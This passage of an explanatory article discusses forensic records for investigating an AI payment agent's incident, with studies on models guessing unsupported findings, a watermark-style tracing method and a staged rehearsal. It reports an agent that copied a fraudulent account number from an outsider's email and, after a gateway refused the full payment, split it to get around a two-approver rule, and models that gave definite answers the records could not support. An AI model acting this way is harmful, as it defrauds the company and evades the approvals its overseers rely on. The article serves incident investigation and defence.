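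*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI models do when that table is missing. The researchers gave two models 64 cases from simulated banking tasks and asked which of the earlier records containing a given value, such as an account number, the agent had cited. In 28 of the cases, the models could not know without the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of those 28, and 22 of its answers were right. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 21, and 12 were right. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21.

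So many of the guesses were right that a reader could easily mistake them for findings. The difference would become clear only when someone, perhaps the bank's lawyer, asked which record supported the answer.

Even with the table, each model made between 12 and 16 errors across the 64 cases, depending on how the researchers labelled the inputs. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made none. The cases all come from one simulated environment, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, an ordinary program can search for an account number, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

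### Removing one record at a time

With every record, the company can answer most of the questions it will face. A false account number arrived by email, and the agent copied it into the register. After the gateway refused the full payment, the agent split it. The user d.okafor approved both halves within seven seconds, from a screen that did not show the account number. The company had also let the agent change bank details without approval, which made it possible to redirect the money.

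Some questions would remain open even with complete records. Whether the agent broke the two-approver rule depends on whether the €10,000 limit applied to each payment or to each invoice. If the policy doesn't specify, the logs can't settle the question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also treats what an approver understood as impossible to establish from records.

The next table removes one record at a time and leaves the others in place. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) similarly removes signals such as identity, decisions or the origin of information from agent monitoring data, and measures which diagnoses are still possible.

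| Missing record | Conclusion the company loses | What it can still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the email | That an outsider supplied the false number, and not that the model invented it or garbled a real one | The mail server's log shows that a message arrived two minutes before the change |
| Blocked call for €18,800 | That the agent split the payment after a refusal | Both payments cite the same invoice, but they could be ordinary instalments |
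| Agent's identity, if the logs show only "finance-service" | That the agent, and not a clerk or another program, changed the details and requested the payments | The transcript attributes the calls to the agent, but no independent record confirms it |
| Copy of the approval screen | That d.okafor could not have seen the account number | Who approved each payment, and when |
| Old bank details | That this update introduced the false number, since it might have replaced 90417 with the same number | Hallam can supply its correct account, and earlier bank statements show where its money used to go |
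| Provider's copy, deleted after 30 days | An outside check on the company's own transcript | Almost everything, if the company saved the context itself |

The email's text may be the most damaging record to lose. Without it, the company might not be able to show whether the cause was fraud by an outsider or a software error. An insurer might cover the fraud but not the error, and the two need different repairs. The company would also have no wording to search for when checking whether the same sender had written to it about other suppliers.

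Without the record of the blocked call, an investigator might recommend a better approval screen and never learn that the agent had found a way around the two-approver rule.

If the company relied on the provider's copy of the prompts, it lost the text of the email on 2 April as well. Saul recommends checking that retention periods cover the average time taken to detect an incident. An average is too short, because the records of incidents that take longer to discover would already be gone. A payment fraud discovered only when the supplier complains is likely to be one of those incidents. The company should keep records for at least the longest time it realistically expects discovery to take.

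Missing records also hurt a company defending itself more than they hurt its accuser. Under the rules in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated exception contradicts a claim about many actions, even if other records are missing. To support such a claim, the company must show that it captured every relevant action and that each one complied. If the company has assured its insurer that approvers always see the receiving account, the copy of d.okafor's screen is enough to refute it, but proving it true would take evidence for every payment in the period.

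### What can be recovered without logs

Other sources can sometimes replace a lost log. Backups of the supplier register from the nights of 2 and 3 March would contain the old and new account numbers, which would date the change to within a day. Hallam's sent mail could help show that it never announced a new bank. Neither source would show that the agent made the change.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss of names and logs when several agents write a document together and someone pastes it into an email. The paper's method, implicit execution tracing, supplies the hidden signals that Nian and colleagues use as evidence in *Auditable Agents*.

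A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and then choosing a token, usually a high-scoring one. Implicit execution tracing slightly adjusts those scores, using a secret key that belongs to the agent and the text just before the token. Over many tokens, the agent chooses the favoured ones a little more often than it otherwise would. The auditor holds a register of all the keys and tests the finished text against each one:

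```
f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + ... + x_{t+w−1}(a)] / w
```

Here x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the key of agent a, and w is the number of tokens averaged, which was 64 in the main tests. The average stays positive with the right key but is close to zero with the wrong one, because the scores roughly cancel out. The auditor moves along the text and marks a boundary wherever a different agent's key starts to fit best.

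The researchers tested the method on teams of four to six agents organised in three ways. It matched tokens to agents with 81.8% to 86.7% accuracy, while two ordinary language models guessing from the same text scored less than 33%. Adding the signal made no clear difference to the agents' results on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

In a separate test, an AI evaluator read transcripts of failed jobs and had to identify the agent at fault, which is harder than identifying who wrote a passage. With the agents' names intact, it found the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it searched. With the names removed, it was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases when the hidden signal was present, and in at most 4.2% when it was not. The signal therefore makes up for a good part of the missing names, but an operator could not assign blame based on answers that are wrong more than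 three-quarters of the time. The evaluator was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a stronger one might do better.

An operator that rents a model usually can't adjust the token scores this way and would need the provider to do it. Rewriting the text also weakens the signal. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and the researchers did not test attempts to remove or forge the signal.

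In the invoice case, the signal would be of little use because the evidence is only an account number and two amounts. These are too short to carry the signal and leave the model almost no choice of wording. *Auditable Agents* itself acknowledges that recovery is no substitute for good logging.

### A rehearsal before deployment

An operator can find out which rows of the missing-record table apply to it by staging the incident before the agent handles real money. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with practical drills in which teams analyse logs and measure their response times. Saul suggests having analysts retrieve the evidence themselves, using a reference card that lists the log and query for each question.

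For the invoice agent, an organiser sets up a test environment with an invented supplier, a payment system that moves no money, and a planted email. The organiser writes down every step and its time as it happens. If the agent ignores the email, the organiser can tell it to change the bank details and split the payment, because the exercise tests the records, not the agent's judgement.

A colleague who knows nothing about the plan acts as the investigator and is told only that a supplier has not been paid. To simulate the 41-day delay, the organiser hides every record that the company's current settings would have deleted by then.

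The investigator answers a fixed list of questions, such as where the account number came from, what it replaced, who approved the payments and what they saw. For each question, the investigator must either cite a record that supports the answer or state that the question cannot be settled and name the missing record. The scoring below adapts the method of Yun and colleagues, who count supported answers separately from justified refusals to answer. The numbers are invented.

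| Result | Questions | Points for the investigator | Points for the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported by the cited record | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Correctly reports that the records can't settle the question | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Right answer, but no record supports it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The investigator scores 10 out of 12 and the records score 7. The three questions that the records couldn't answer show which fields are missing, and the lucky guess probably shows a fourth. For the wrong answer, the organiser should check whether the right record existed. If it did, the investigator needs better tools or training rather than more logging.

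The company can also calculate coverage using the organiser's list of steps as the true count. The company should time the practical tasks too, such as revoking the agent's access, suspending deletion and getting an export from each vendor. SC Media proposes a two-minute limit for tracing any active agent credential back to the person who authorised the work.

A second round with a different investigator can test how people handle a missing record. The organiser hides one record, such as the copy of the approval screen, and asks the same questions. The correct answer to "Could the clerk see the account number?" is now that nobody can tell from the remaining records. An investigator who answers "no" because approval screens usually omit the number gets no point, even though the answer is true.
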